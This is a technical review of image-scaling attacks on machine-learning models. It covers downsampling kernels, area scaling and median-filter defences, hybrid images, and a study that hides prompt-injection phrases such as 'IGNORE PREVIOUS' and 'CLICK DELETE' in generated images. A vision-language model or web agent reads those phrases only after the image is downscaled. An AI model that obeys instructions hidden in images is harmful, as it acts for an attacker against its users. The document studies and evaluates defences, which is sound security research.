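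With wide, overlapping kernels, an attacker must therefore make especially large changes to the image to produce fine detail in the target, while broad areas of light and dark require about as much change as they do under area scaling.

### Counting the pixels that matter

Quiring and colleagues offer a quicker test that needs no matrices. The share r of source pixels that a downsampler uses satisfies

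r ≤ σₕσᵥ / (βₕβᵥ)

where σ is the kernel width, β is the scaling ratio, and the subscripts stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. At a ratio of 4 in both directions, a kernel of width 1 uses at most 1/16 of the pixels, a kernel of width 2 at most a quarter, and a kernel of width 4 may use all of them. At a ratio of 10, those limits fall to 1%, 4% and 16%. The right-hand side can exceed one when kernels overlap, because it then counts some pixels more than once.

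An attacker can make smaller changes when the share of pixels in use, r, is small. If the kernels don't overlap and their weights sum to one, the average squared change need not exceed r times the average squared gap. With 4% of the pixels in use, the attacker can therefore produce a shift of 100 levels with a root-mean-square change of 20 or less.

However, a large share does not guarantee that the attacker must make a large change. Suppose a kernel covers all 16 pixels of a block but gives one of them a weight of 0.85 and the other 15 a weight of 0.01 each. Every pixel affects the output, so r is 100%, yet the formula gives a root-mean-square change of only 29 levels for a shift of 100, close to the 25 levels for nearest-neighbour scaling.

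This is why the researchers set two requirements for a robust downsampler. It should use every source pixel at least once, so the kernel width σ must be at least the scaling ratio β. It should also weight the pixels equally. Overlap between neighbouring kernels adds further protection. Area scaling meets both requirements in all three libraries they inspected, although its blocks do not overlap. Pillow's other kernels, apart from nearest-neighbour, widen with the ratio and overlap heavily, but they weight pixels unequally.

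Reading every pixel takes time, which may matter in a system that must respond immediately. Weighting all pixels equally also blurs the picture and may remove structure that a classifier needs.

### Attacks on wide kernels and area scaling

Quiring and colleagues tested the theory on 600 source photographs from ImageNet, each paired at random with a target photograph from a different category. VGG19 classified the shrunken images. To see the effect of the scaling ratio, the researchers chose 120 sources for each of five ranges: 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 7.5, and 7.5 to 10.

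They also showed 36 volunteers attack images, three from each band. The volunteers could choose one or more of three categories: the source's, the hidden target's, and an unrelated one. An attack counted as a success if a volunteer chose only the source's category.

The standard attack got the target through the downsampler in practically every case, as judged by whether VGG19 assigned the image to the target's category. This held for all three libraries except with Pillow's bilinear scaling, where the rate was 87% because the solver found no solution for some image pairs. Hiding the target from people was harder. With the fixed-width kernels of OpenCV and TensorFlow, volunteers missed most attacks once the scaling ratio exceeded 5, but with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic kernels, they spotted the hidden picture every time.

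The researchers then designed an attack specifically for Pillow. The standard attack was noticeable because it changed too many pixels, so they let the new one change two pixels freely and limited changes to the rest to 10 levels. They tried it on 120 pairs at ratios between 4 and 5. It never worked against bilinear scaling. Against bicubic scaling, it produced the target for one pair (0.83%), and the target was plainly visible in the full-size image. This is good evidence that this particular combination of a few large changes and many small ones does not work, but an attacker could choose other limits.

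Area scaling required different attacks because it averages rectangular blocks, while the original method works on rows and columns. One attack spread small changes over the whole block until its average reached the target value. The other changed as few pixels as possible, setting them one by one to 0 or 255 until the average reached the target.

Both attacks produced the target every time, and both ruined the source. The average PSNR was 8.6 decibels for the attack that spread its changes and 6.7 for the one that concentrated them, equivalent to root-mean-square changes of about 95 and 118 levels. Concentrating the changes still requires altering many pixels. To raise a block of 16 pixels from 100 to an average of 200, the attacker has to turn ten of them white and brighten an eleventh. The root-mean-square change is then 123 levels, compared with 100 if every pixel is raised equally. In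 the experiment, this attack typically changed about half the pixels in an image, and never less than 28%. The researchers could not recognise the source even in the five images with the fewest changed pixels.

The attacker can do better by choosing a source that suits the target. For each target, the researchers found the source whose shrunken version was closest to it, then kept the 100 best pairs. The average PSNR rose to 16 decibels for the spread-out attack and 12 decibels for the concentrated one.

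The researchers count an attack as a failure if it falls below 15 decibels, so by that rule the average attack of this kind, at 16 decibels, did not fail. They judged that area scaling withstood it by looking at the images, in which they say the target was always visible. They report results from volunteers for the standard attacks and for the median filter, but none for area scaling.

The verdict is probably right, because the minimum-change formula gives a reason to expect it. Under area scaling, 16 decibels means that the target and the shrunken source were about that similar before the attack, so the attacker had found a better-matched pair rather than a weakness in the downsampler. A larger collection of photographs would presumably contain even closer pairs, so the average could rise further without the attacks becoming any less visible.

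PSNR can also mislead in the other direction because it averages over the whole picture. If the target differs from the shrunken source by 100 levels over only 2% of its area, the attack image scores 25 decibels under area scaling. That reaches the threshold for a strong match, but anyone looking at the altered 2% would notice the change. For small insertions, the contrast within the altered area matters more than the overall score.

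### Switching on anti-aliasing

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) tested a defence that many developers already have, the anti-aliasing option in TensorFlow's resizing function. The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each once as a visible picture of 2000 by 2000 pixels and once as a hidden picture of 299 by 299.

The attack involved no optimisation. Ordinary bilinear scaling computes each output pixel as a weighted average of four source pixels, so Lohn copied the hidden picture's value into all four, which gives the same output whatever the weights. At this ratio of about 6.7, the copied pixels make up roughly 9% of the large image.

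| Inception V3's first choice matched | Default scaling | With anti-aliasing |
|---|---|---|
| The picture, when nothing was hidden | 86.9% | 85.0% |
| The hidden picture, under attack | 86.6% | 0.3% |
| The visible picture, under attack | 0.2% | 82.1% |

Under the default settings, the classifier recognised the hidden pictures almost as reliably as ordinary ones. Anti-aliasing reduced the recognition rate for hidden pictures to about chance. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by around two percentage points, which Lohn attributes to blurring, and could make resizing large images orders of magnitude slower.

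The attack also lowered the classifier's accuracy on the visible pictures by about three points, even with anti-aliasing on. Plain averaging shows why some trace of the hidden picture remains. If 9% of the pixels in each block belong to the hidden picture, the output is 91% visible picture and 9% hidden picture. Where the two pictures differ by 100 levels, the output differs from the visible picture by 9 levels. Quiring and colleagues noticed similar traces after area scaling. These were too weak to make VGG19 predict the target's class, but sometimes strong enough to stop it from predicting the source's class.

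The attack reveals the hidden picture only at the intended output size, but it can reduce accuracy at others. VGG16, which is similar to VGG19 and takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, almost never recognised the pictures hidden for 299 by 299. But its accuracy on the visible pictures fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, because stray pixels from the hidden ones got into its input. An attacker can also target two sizes at once. Lohn made a file that showed a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 by 299 and a boat at 224 by 224.

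The 0.3% figure measures how well anti-aliasing works against an attack designed for a downsampler without it. Lohn did not test an attacker who knew that anti-aliasing was on, and he claimed only that the defence eliminates the threat in the form he tested. He expected that an attacker who knew would have to alter the source extensively, and the minimum-change formula supports this expectation for attacks that replace a whole photograph.

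### Repairing the pixels before scaling

The second defence that Quiring and colleagues propose is a selective median filter, which replaces the attacker's pixels rather than diluting them as averaging does. The filter runs before an ordinary downsampler and, like the attack, relies on knowing which pixels the downsampler will read.

1. From the algorithm and the two image sizes, the filter lists every source pixel that affects the output.
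2. Around each listed pixel, it places a window twice the scaling ratio in width and height.
3. It ignores the listed pixel itself and any other listed pixels inside the window, since the attacker may have altered them all.
4. It sorts the remaining values and writes the middle one, the median, into the listed pixel.
5. The downsampler then runs as usual on the repaired image.

At a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, each window has 64 pixels, four of which are on the list. If an attacker paints every listed pixel black in a light grey image of brightness 200, the other 60 are still 200. The filter restores the listed pixels to 200, and the downsampler returns light grey. An average over the whole window would be slightly too dark because it would include the black pixels.

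Other filters of this type can have the opposite effect and bring out the hidden picture. *Decamouflage* (2020) describes an attack-detection method that does this by taking the smallest value in each block instead of the middle one.

The selective filter needs pixels that the downsampler ignores, so it works best for narrow kernels at high ratios, which leave many such pixels. Area scaling would leave none to rebuild from, but the repair is also less necessary there.

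The researchers ran the filter on all the earlier attack images that had both produced the target and escaped notice. After filtering, none produced the target, and VGG19 gave the same prediction as for the original source on 99.6% to 100% of them, depending on the library and algorithm. This is the filter's main advantage over area scaling, which blocks the target but may not restore the original prediction. The filter left predictions unchanged on 98.9% to 99.6% of unaltered photographs.

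The median filter is slow because each repaired pixel requires a median over a window whose area grows with the square of the scaling ratio, from 64 pixels at ratio 4 to 400 at ratio 10. In timings over 2,000 images, the filter was far slower than nearest-neighbour scaling alone, but still almost ten times faster than running VGG19 on the result. A suggested faster alternative is to take a random pixel from the window instead of the median, with some loss of quality.

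### Attacking the median filter

An attacker who knows about the filter can also alter the surrounding pixels. Suppose a very small window contains the values 90, 95, 100, 110 and 120 after the filter sets aside the listed pixels. The median is 100. To make the filter return 200, the attacker has to raise three of the five values to 200, and 100, 110 and 120 require the smallest changes. Raising only 110 and 120 would leave the median at 100.

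Quiring and colleagues prove that this method, which starts with the values nearest the desired one, is the best possible if the windows don't overlap. No other method changes fewer pixels or achieves a smaller total change or sum of squared changes. Their filter's windows do overlap, however, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. The researchers relied on experiments for that case.

In those experiments, the attack began to produce the target only when it could change about 40% of the pixels in each window. Changing 20% already left clear traces, and in the successful examples shown at about 40%, the attack image is visibly a mixture of source and target. Volunteers identified the hidden category in the vast majority of cases.

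In a few cases, they named only the source, which counts as a successful attack under the study's own rule. The researchers looked at these images and concluded that they were so distorted that any category was hard to make out. That explanation is reasonable, but it again replaces the rule with a judgement about particular pictures. A badly damaged image might still get past someone who glances at it.

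In the earlier example, the attacker moves every output pixel by 100 levels. If the source is a flat grey and the ratio is 4, shifting the medians requires changing about half the pixels that nearest-neighbour scaling ignores. The overlap between windows doesn't reduce this share, because each of those pixels lies in four windows but each window needs about 30 changed pixels. The listed pixels can stay as they are, since the filter overwrites them. The root-mean-square change is about 68 levels, or 11 decibels, which is less than the 100 levels that area scaling demands but far more than the 25 levels for nearest-neighbour scaling without a filter. Like area scaling, the filter also stops the attacker from gaining much by enlarging the source.

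In textured parts of an image, defeating a median filter can require smaller changes than defeating area scaling when the target value is close to the current median. In the window of five values, an attacker who wanted 105 instead of 200 could get it by raising a single pixel from 100 to 105. Raising the output of area scaling by the same 5 levels, from an average of 103 to 108, would require raising the five values by a total of 25.

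### What "all possible attack variants" covers

The same broad claim appears outside the 2020 paper. In a 2020 press release from TU Braunschweig, the researchers' university, co-author Konrad Rieck said that the method "makes an attack impossible". Quiring, Müller and Rieck later called the 2020 defences "provably effective" in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023).

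The 2020 paper proves something narrower. For a given source, target and set of non-overlapping windows, it gives the fewest pixels and the smallest amount that an attacker must change to defeat the median filter. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they cannot derive a general bound because these figures depend on the pair of images. The same is true of area scaling, where the minimum-change formula gives the exact minimum for each pair, but that minimum falls to zero as the target approaches the shrunken source. A proof covering every pair would need a minimum distance between pictures that mean different things, and no such minimum exists when distance is measured by brightness.

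The experiments give strong evidence for a more limited claim. If an attacker wants to replace one ordinary photograph with an unrelated one at a ratio between 2 and 10, area scaling or the selective median filter will force changes that people can see, even if the attacker knows the defence.

The claim does not extend to attackers who need only a small change in the output. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) point out that the median filter is strong because the target value is far from the existing median, and they got past it by hiding an adversarial example instead of a second photograph. In their later paper, Quiring, Müller and Rieck distinguish attacks that replace the whole picture from those that alter one area, such as adding a small box to a corner. The 2020 tests covered only the first kind. For area scaling, at least, the formula still applies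 within the altered area. The average brightness of each block must change by as much as the output pixel does, so a bold mark in the output requires an equally bold one in the source.

The tests also did not cover attacks that start before the image file exists. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) describes one that alters a camera's raw sensor data so that the camera's processing turns the altered points into the pixels that a downsampler will keep.

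A more basic limitation is that this approach assumes the attacker starts from an existing picture and must stay close to it. An attacker who generates the entire image only needs it to have the intended appearance. Zhao and colleagues tested simple filters against their generated images, whose hidden instructions become readable at 64 by 64 pixels. Without a defence, 68 of 100 images worked, and 67 did with area resampling, a median filter or a Gaussian blur.

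This result doesn't contradict the 2020 findings. The attack relied on shrinking the image by a factor of 8 to a very small size, and it tested concealment by whether a model, not a person, could read the words at full size. The median filter used a plain 3 by 3 window, whereas the selective filter would use a 16 by 16 window at that ratio. But even a perfect average would have been the wrong defense, because the generator had built the hidden words into the broad pattern of light and dark, which area scaling is designed to preserve, rather than into a few heavily weighted pixels.

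## What an ideal low-pass filter still lets through

Like averaging, a perfect low-pass filter can produce a small image that means something different from the large one, even though it removes all aliasing.

### What a perfect small copy contains

Fine and coarse detail differ in spatial frequency, the number of times a pattern repeats across the image. One cycle is a light stripe and a dark stripe, so it needs at least two pixels. A copy 64 pixels wide can therefore hold frequencies up to 32 cycles per image, and a copy 336 pixels wide can hold up to 168.

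When a 512-pixel image shrinks to 64 pixels, an ideal filter removes all frequencies above 32 cycles per image and leaves those below unchanged. The small copy therefore contains only what was already in the large image, in the same place and at the same strength.

But people viewing an image at full size tend to recognise things from edges and texture, much of which lies above 32 cycles. If the fine detail shows one thing and the coarse structure another, the viewer goes by the detail, while the model receives only the coarse structure.

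### Hybrid images

Oliva, Torralba and Schyns (2006), in *Hybrid images*, describe how to build such a picture from two photographs. They blur one photograph, remove the coarse structure from the other, and add the results:

H = I₁ · G₁ + I₂ · (1 − G₂)

Here I₁ is the photograph to be seen from far away and I₂ the one to be seen up close. G₁ and G₂ are Gaussian low-pass filters, and the multiplication applies separately to each spatial frequency. A filter's cut-off is the frequency at which it halves the strength of a pattern. One of their examples has cut-offs of 16 cycles per image for G₁ and 48 for G₂. The formula then gives these strengths:

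| Cycles per image | Strength of the coarse picture | Strength of the fine picture | Smallest copy that can hold this detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 84% | 2% | 16 pixels wide |
| 16 | 50% | 7% | 32 pixels wide |
| 32 | 6% | 27% | 64 pixels wide |
| 64 | Almost 0% | 71% | 128 pixels wide |
| 168 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 336 pixels wide |

A 64-pixel copy contains only the detail in the first three rows. The coarse picture dominates up to about 25 cycles, and a little of the fine picture appears above that. A 336-pixel copy contains both pictures, much as the original does.

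In one published example, viewers see a tiger up close and a cheetah from far away. Symmetrical or repetitive shapes in the coarse picture weaken the effect because they are hard to ignore at any distance. Aligning the two animals' eyes, mouths and heads strengthens it, because the viewer then takes the cheetah's blurred outlines for part of the tiger. Using colour only in the fine picture also helps. If the two filters overlap too much, the image looks ambiguous up close.

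### Viewing distance and the eye

Stepping back from a picture has much the same effect as shrinking it, because the visibility of a pattern depends on how many cycles it has per degree of the field of view. An image about 21 centimetres wide spans 20 degrees when seen from 60 centimetres. A 64-pixel copy holds at most 32 cycles, so its finest detail is at 32 / 20 = 1.6 cycles per degree, while that of a 336-pixel copy is at 168 / 20 = 8.4. From 2.4 metres the image spans about 5 degrees, so the same 32 cycles appear at 6.4 cycles per degree, and finer patterns become too small to see.

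Eyes are more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the faintest contrast a person can detect. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *The Contrast Sensitivity Function*, describe the curve of sensitivity against frequency as the boundary between visible and invisible patterns. The curve is bell-shaped, but it peaks at different frequencies in different tests. *The Biophysics of Visual Edge Detection* gives a peak of around 4 cycles per degree. In *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss*, the peak averaged 2.2 in 15 people with normal sight. *Biometry and visual function of a healthy cohort in Leipzig, Germany* reports a peak at 6 and the lowest sensitivity at 18, the finest pattern tested.

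For an image spanning 20 degrees of visual angle, the 64-pixel copy therefore contains only spatial frequencies below the range the viewer sees best. The 336-pixel copy includes all three of those peaks.

The coarse picture is still visible, so viewers who miss the cheetah are overlooking something their eyes can detect. The 15 people could detect a contrast of about 0.65% at their peak, and the Leipzig participants were more sensitive at 1.5 cycles per degree than at 18.

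Earlier experiments by Schyns and Oliva, which Oliva and colleagues summarise, show how easily this happens. People who saw a hybrid scene for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, whereas those who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. They did not realise there were two pictures. The task also mattered. When a hybrid face appeared for 50 milliseconds, people judged its emotion from the coarse face but judged its sex from the coarse and fine faces equally often. An attacker therefore cannot be certain which picture a person will report, though someone who views the image for a normal length of time will usually report the fine one.

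### Generating both pictures together

Hybrid images made from existing photographs work only if the two pictures fit together. Image generators remove this restriction. *Resolution Attack* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that starts with random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written prompt. At each step, the method predicts the noise twice, for example once for a guitar and once for a dog, and combines the fine part of the guitar prediction with the coarse part of the dog prediction.

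This method applies the hybrid formula throughout the drawing process, so the generator can produce a guitar whose shadows and outlines suit a dog. The first 20 of the 300 steps use only the dog prompt, because diffusion models settle the broad layout first. The next 260 use both prompts, and the last 20 use only the guitar prompt.

The main test used 1,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels, 100 for each of ten visible subjects. The hidden subject was always a dog. The researchers shrank each image to 64 by 64, a scaling ratio of 8, and gave both versions to twelve models. The table shows results for eight of them. Five are conventional classifiers, and three connect images with language: CLIP matches pictures to labels, BLIP-2 writes captions, and LLaVA 1.5 answers questions.

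| Model | Full-size image recognised as the visible subject | 64-pixel copy recognised as a dog |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| VGG19 | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| InceptionV3 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| EfficientNet | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| DenseNet | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| CLIP | 92.1% | 34.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 72.1% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 71.8% | 68.9% |

The paper also gives a combined success rate, defined as the share of images that a model recognised as intended at both sizes. For ResNet-50 the figure is 71.4%, which is impossible under that definition because the model recognised only 68.5% of the full-size images. The figure would make sense as a share of the images that ResNet-50 got right at full size, in which case the attack worked on about 49% of all the images.

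When the visible subject was outside the classifiers' categories, such as "delicious food", BLIP-2 and LLaVA found the dog in about 90% of the small copies. The researchers did not report what the models recognised in these images at full size. A variant of the attack hides a particular photograph instead of just any dog. It takes the starting noise from that photograph and uses the photograph's outlines to guide the generator.

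Larger canvases gave the generator more room for fine detail. Increasing the size from 512 to 768 pixels raised the combined rate for all five classifiers. For InceptionV3, it rose from 43.6% to 68.9%. Yu and colleagues say the images also deceive people, but they support this with sample pictures and automatic similarity scores and did not test it on viewers.

### Hiding written instructions

A hidden instruction can do more damage than a hidden picture of a dog, even if it is only a few words long. Zhao and colleagues hid phrases such as "IGNORE PREVIOUS" and "CLICK DELETE" in busy scenes, including a woven basket of coffee beans and a snow-covered pine forest. They used ControlNet, an add-on that makes a diffusion model follow a given layout, and supplied the phrase in black letters on white as the layout.

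They then improved the generator in rounds:

1. The generator produced 5,000 candidate images at 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, tried to read each one at full size and after Lanczos scaling to 64 by 64.
3. The researchers kept the images whose phrase it missed at full size but read in the small copy.
4. They trained the early layers of ControlNet on those images, with added noise to discourage smooth areas in which the words would stand out.

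The share of candidates that passed rose from 29.5% to 65.4% after two rounds. The researchers used the third-round generator for the main test because a fourth round made the results worse.

That test paired 30 phrases with 10 scenes to make 300 images. Four commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash) had to describe each image and report any text or messages in it. Another model compared their answers with the hidden phrase. An attack counted as a success if the tested model missed the phrase at 512 pixels and recovered it from the smaller copy.

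| Width of the smaller copy | Scaling ratio | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 1.5 | 5.60% |

At 64 pixels, all four models fell between 54% and 63%. At 128 pixels they ranged from 7.0% for Gemini to 30.7% for Claude, and at the two larger sizes none exceeded 10.7%. The attack doesn't depend entirely on the special training, since QR-Monster, a publicly available version of ControlNet, averaged 41.08% at 64 pixels without it.

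In a separate test, the researchers tried ordinary filters on 100 images from an earlier stage of training, with Qwen2.5-VL as the only reader. Area resampling, a median filter and a Gaussian blur made almost no difference. With JPEG compression followed by area resampling, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 68% without a defence. None of these differences was statistically significant.

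The blur was also mild. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps about 93% of a pattern's strength at 32 cycles per image, the finest detail that a 64-pixel copy can hold. A heavier blur would mostly remove the texture that conceals the words, and a blur heavy enough to erase the words would also remove most of what a 64-pixel image can show.

These percentages come from a lenient judge that accepted partial matches. On 70 images from the same set, the success rate without a defence was 61.4% with that judge but 15.7% with one that required an exact match. Many of the apparent successes therefore involved recovering only part of an instruction.

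A final experiment placed the images on web pages that AI agents were operating. Each page had ordinary buttons, ten elements controlled by the attacker, and one image at its full 512 pixels. The agent based on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden phrase in 67.67% of cases, compared with 37.33% for baseline images, and the GPT-4o agent reported it in 30.33%, compared with 12.67%. But the agents took an action that the attacker wanted in only 4.00% and 3.67% of cases respectively, compared with baselines of 2.33% and 1.67%. The difference was about five or six incidents in 300.

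The agents' task was to identify hidden text, which few real users would request. The results also weaken the claim that the phrases are unreadable at full size, because an agent told to look for a phrase often found it in an image displayed at 512 pixels, unless its own software had shrunk the view.

### Text that a model misses may be obvious to people

Zhao and colleagues did not test human readers and explicitly avoid claiming that people cannot perceive the words.

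*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 images in which thin, sharp outlines spell one text and soft shading spells another. It tests ten people and six commercial models on these images at the same two sizes, 512 and 64 pixels.

| Share of texts read exactly | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp outlines at 512 pixels | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| Soft shading at 512 pixels | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
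| Sharp outlines at 64 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Soft shading at 64 pixels | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

If the shaded text were a malicious instruction, almost every image would count as a successful attack under Zhao and colleagues' rule, because the models missed the text at 512 pixels and read it at 64. But people could easily read nearly all of it at full size. Telling the models to look for a second text in the shading hardly helped.

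Other studies have found the same pattern. The models in *SemVink* (2025) recognised at most 5.36% of hidden words and objects at full size, but 91% to 100% after the images were shrunk to 32 to 128 pixels. In *SMSP* (2026), people read hidden characters almost perfectly, while the accuracy of all six models fell by more than 65% compared with plain text.

Some people already exploit this weakness to do the opposite, showing people text that an automated moderator will miss. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 such images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. They scored transcriptions from 0 to 100 by similarity to the correct text. People scored 98.6, and four leading models scored between 8.3 and 24.4.

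People may find Zhao and colleagues' images harder to read than these, because the generator had to hide the words in texture. Only a test with human viewers could show whether this is true.

The same research helps explain why the success rate fell so sharply between 64 and 336 pixels. The most likely cause is the fine texture that larger copies keep, which makes it harder for the model to recognize the hidden words. The words are still there, because a larger copy preserves coarse structure at least as well as a smaller one. The test involved no human viewers, so neither eyesight nor the example of an image spanning 20 degrees can explain the drop.

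Peng and colleagues tested this explanation on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. With the input fixed at 64 image tokens, blurring away more of the fine detail raised the model's score from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less. But removing detail doesn't help every model. Replacing the original with a 40-by-40-pixel copy raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 18.2 to 44.9, but lowered Claude Opus 5's from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's from 8.3 to 6.3.

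### Is the filter at fault?

At 64 pixels, people and models read the same text in İncidelen and colleagues' images, so the small copy was not misleading in itself. At 512 pixels they disagreed about the same file, before the researchers had shrunk anything. This is strong evidence that the disagreement came from differences in viewing size and in how people and models use fine detail, rather than from the filter. An ideal filter only determines which details reach the model.

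The earlier definition of a secure step leads to the same conclusion. A viewer up close would say that both the tiger-cheetah hybrid and a version with only the tiger's fine detail show a tiger. At 64 pixels, the hybrid becomes a cheetah and the other version becomes a faint pattern on grey. The two large images are far apart in average change per pixel, because adding the coarse cheetah alters the brightness across the whole picture. An ideal filter can therefore pass a test based on that measure, but it fails a test based on what viewers report.

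Changing the filter cannot solve this without damaging ordinary images, because a filter that removed the cheetah would also remove the coarse structure needed to recognise a real photograph of one. Once both images have been shrunk to nearly the same 64 pixels, no defence that examines only the small copy can tell them apart. A defence has to use the full-size image too, as the ScaleGuard detector proposed by Zhao and colleagues does.

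### The effect at ordinary input sizes

The main reply is that few deployed models receive images as small as 64 pixels. Zhao and colleagues call the reduction from 512 to 64 a stress test and do not assume that deployed systems work at that size. According to *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), the image encoders in these models typically take 224 or 336 pixels and sometimes cut larger images into tiles. Several of the commercial services described earlier accept more than 1,500 pixels along the longer edge.

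The results at 224 and 336 pixels support this reply, and so does the *Resolution Attack* experiment. Its five classifiers resize their input to between 224 and 384 pixels, and they recognised the visible subject in 65% to 90% of the full-size images. The dog became a serious problem only when the researchers first shrank the images to 64 pixels.

But the sweep does not prove that larger inputs are safe. Zhao and colleagues selected and trained for images that worked at 64 pixels, then tested the same images at the other sizes. An attacker aiming at 336 pixels would train for that size. The researchers also kept the source at 512 pixels, so a larger output always meant a smaller scaling ratio. Shrinking a 2,688-pixel source to 336 pixels would keep the original ratio of 8 and leave plenty of fine detail for the downsampler to remove.

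Viewing angle does matter for that attacker. If the 2,688-pixel image spans 20 degrees, any texture that the downsampler removes is finer than 8.4 cycles per degree, beyond the peak of the eye's sensitivity. Everything coarser reaches the model and is easy for the viewer to see. Hiding a large, bold instruction under such fine texture should be difficult, although a viewer who zooms in and sees only part of the image could still miss it. None of these studies tested a large source together with an ordinary input size and human viewers.

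The reply also covers only hidden insertions. Hidden omissions remain possible at any size, because fine detail that a person can read may never reach the model. Oliva and colleagues demonstrated this with a "private font" whose letters consist only of fine detail laid over a coarse, text-like texture. People could read it from less than a metre away but not from two metres. A small enough copy would likewise lose the letters and keep the texture.

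Ordinary small print can have the same effect. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) measured how large text must be for current services to read it. Anthropic's Sonnet needed letters 4.2 pixels high on a 1,024-pixel canvas and 12.0 pixels high on an 8,000-pixel canvas, which the service shrinks. Someone who zooms in on the larger image can comfortably read 8-pixel letters, but the model will usually miss them.

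## Where the filters in working software fall short

No program can apply an ideal low-pass filter exactly, because the filter's kernel is a sinc, a wave that extends infinitely in both directions. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) points out that it would need infinitely many pixels. Software uses short approximations instead, often applies them to the wrong values, and may run them after another step has already damaged the image.

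### Gradual cut-offs, ringing and clipping

A kernel of limited width cuts off gradually, so it weakens some detail that the small image can hold and lets through some that the small image can't. The table compares two common filters at a scaling ratio of 4, where the Nyquist limit corresponds to a pattern that repeats every eight source pixels.

| Pattern repeats every | Ideal filter keeps | Area scaling keeps | Pillow's bilinear filter keeps |
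|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 100% | 91% | 81% |
| 8 pixels (the limit) | Borderline | 65% | 39% |
| 5⅓ pixels | 0% | 32% | 8% |

The last row shows aliasing that the filter failed to stop. In the earlier example, keeping every fourth pixel of the repeating row 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 produces a false pattern with a range of 200 levels. Area scaling turns the same row into 75, 87.5, 100, 112.5, 125 before rounding, which is still a false slope but a quarter as strong. Pillow's bilinear filter, which gives less weight to pixels near the edge of its kernel, returns values between about 95 and 105.

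The equal weights that Quiring and colleagues want for security are not the best weights for suppressing aliasing, so being anti-aliased and being hard to attack are separate properties. This doesn't make area scaling easy to attack, since the minimum-change formula already covers every pattern an attacker could add, fine or coarse.

Bicubic and Lanczos kernels get closer to the ideal by including negative weights, called negative lobes. These sharpen the cut-off but produce ringing, a pair of false bands along each edge. For example, suppose a simplified kernel with weights −0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.1 passes over an edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 200. It returns 35 just before the edge, darker than anything in the source, and 215 just after it, brighter than anything in the source.

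Negative weights also break the guarantee that no output pixel changes by more than the largest change in the source. With the simplified kernel, raising the two middle pixels by 10 levels and lowering the two outer ones by 10 raises the output by 14. Applying the kernel both horizontally and vertically can turn 10-level changes in the source into a change of almost 20 levels in the output.

If the edge runs from 0 to 255 instead, the same kernel produces about −26 and 281. The software clips these to 0 and 255 because an 8-bit image can't store them. Clipping gives an attacker a little more freedom, because any computed value of 0 or below produces a black target pixel. Area scaling doesn't give this freedom, because an average can't fall outside the range of its inputs. Rounding to whole numbers matters less, since it moves each value by at most half a level.

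### Kernel widths in 2020

Even a sensible kernel is easy to attack if it is too narrow for the scaling ratio. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0 and recorded these kernel widths, in source pixels, where β is the scaling ratio:

| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
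| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | Not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

At a ratio of 10, Pillow's bicubic kernel spanned 40 pixels in each direction and OpenCV's spanned four.

Even the narrow widths in the table could overstate how much of the image the software read. For a downsampling ratio β, OpenCV centred its kernel for output pixel p at (p + 0.5) × β − 0.5. At a ratio of 4, the centres are 1.5, 5.5, 9.5 and so on, so a bilinear kernel averages two neighbouring pixels. At a ratio of 5, the centres are 2, 7, 12 and so on, each exactly on a source pixel. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels all have zero weight at every non-zero whole-number distance from their centre, so the software copies only that pixel.

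A developer could ask for Lanczos and get nearest-neighbour scaling. Quiring and colleagues found that this happened in OpenCV at every odd whole-number ratio and in that version of TensorFlow at every whole-number ratio. It did not affect Pillow, which uses wider kernels. An attacker can trigger the problem just by choosing the size of the upload. If the model takes 224 by 224 pixels, an image of 1120 by 1120 has a ratio of 5. Shifting the whole output by 100 levels then takes a root-mean-square change of 20 levels in the upload, half of what a bilinear kernel midway between pixels would require.

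### Current defaults

The defaults have improved since then, though not everywhere.

OpenCV's resizing function still uses bilinear scaling by default, according to OpenCV's *Geometric Image Transformations*. The function has no anti-aliasing switch. The documentation recommends area scaling for shrinking images, but for appearance rather than security, because it generally looks best and avoids moiré (false bands caused by aliasing).

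Pillow 6.0 used nearest-neighbour scaling when a program called its resizing function directly without naming a filter. Version 7.0 changed that default to bicubic. According to the current *Concepts* section of Pillow's documentation, the bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters all resize using every source pixel that may contribute to the output.

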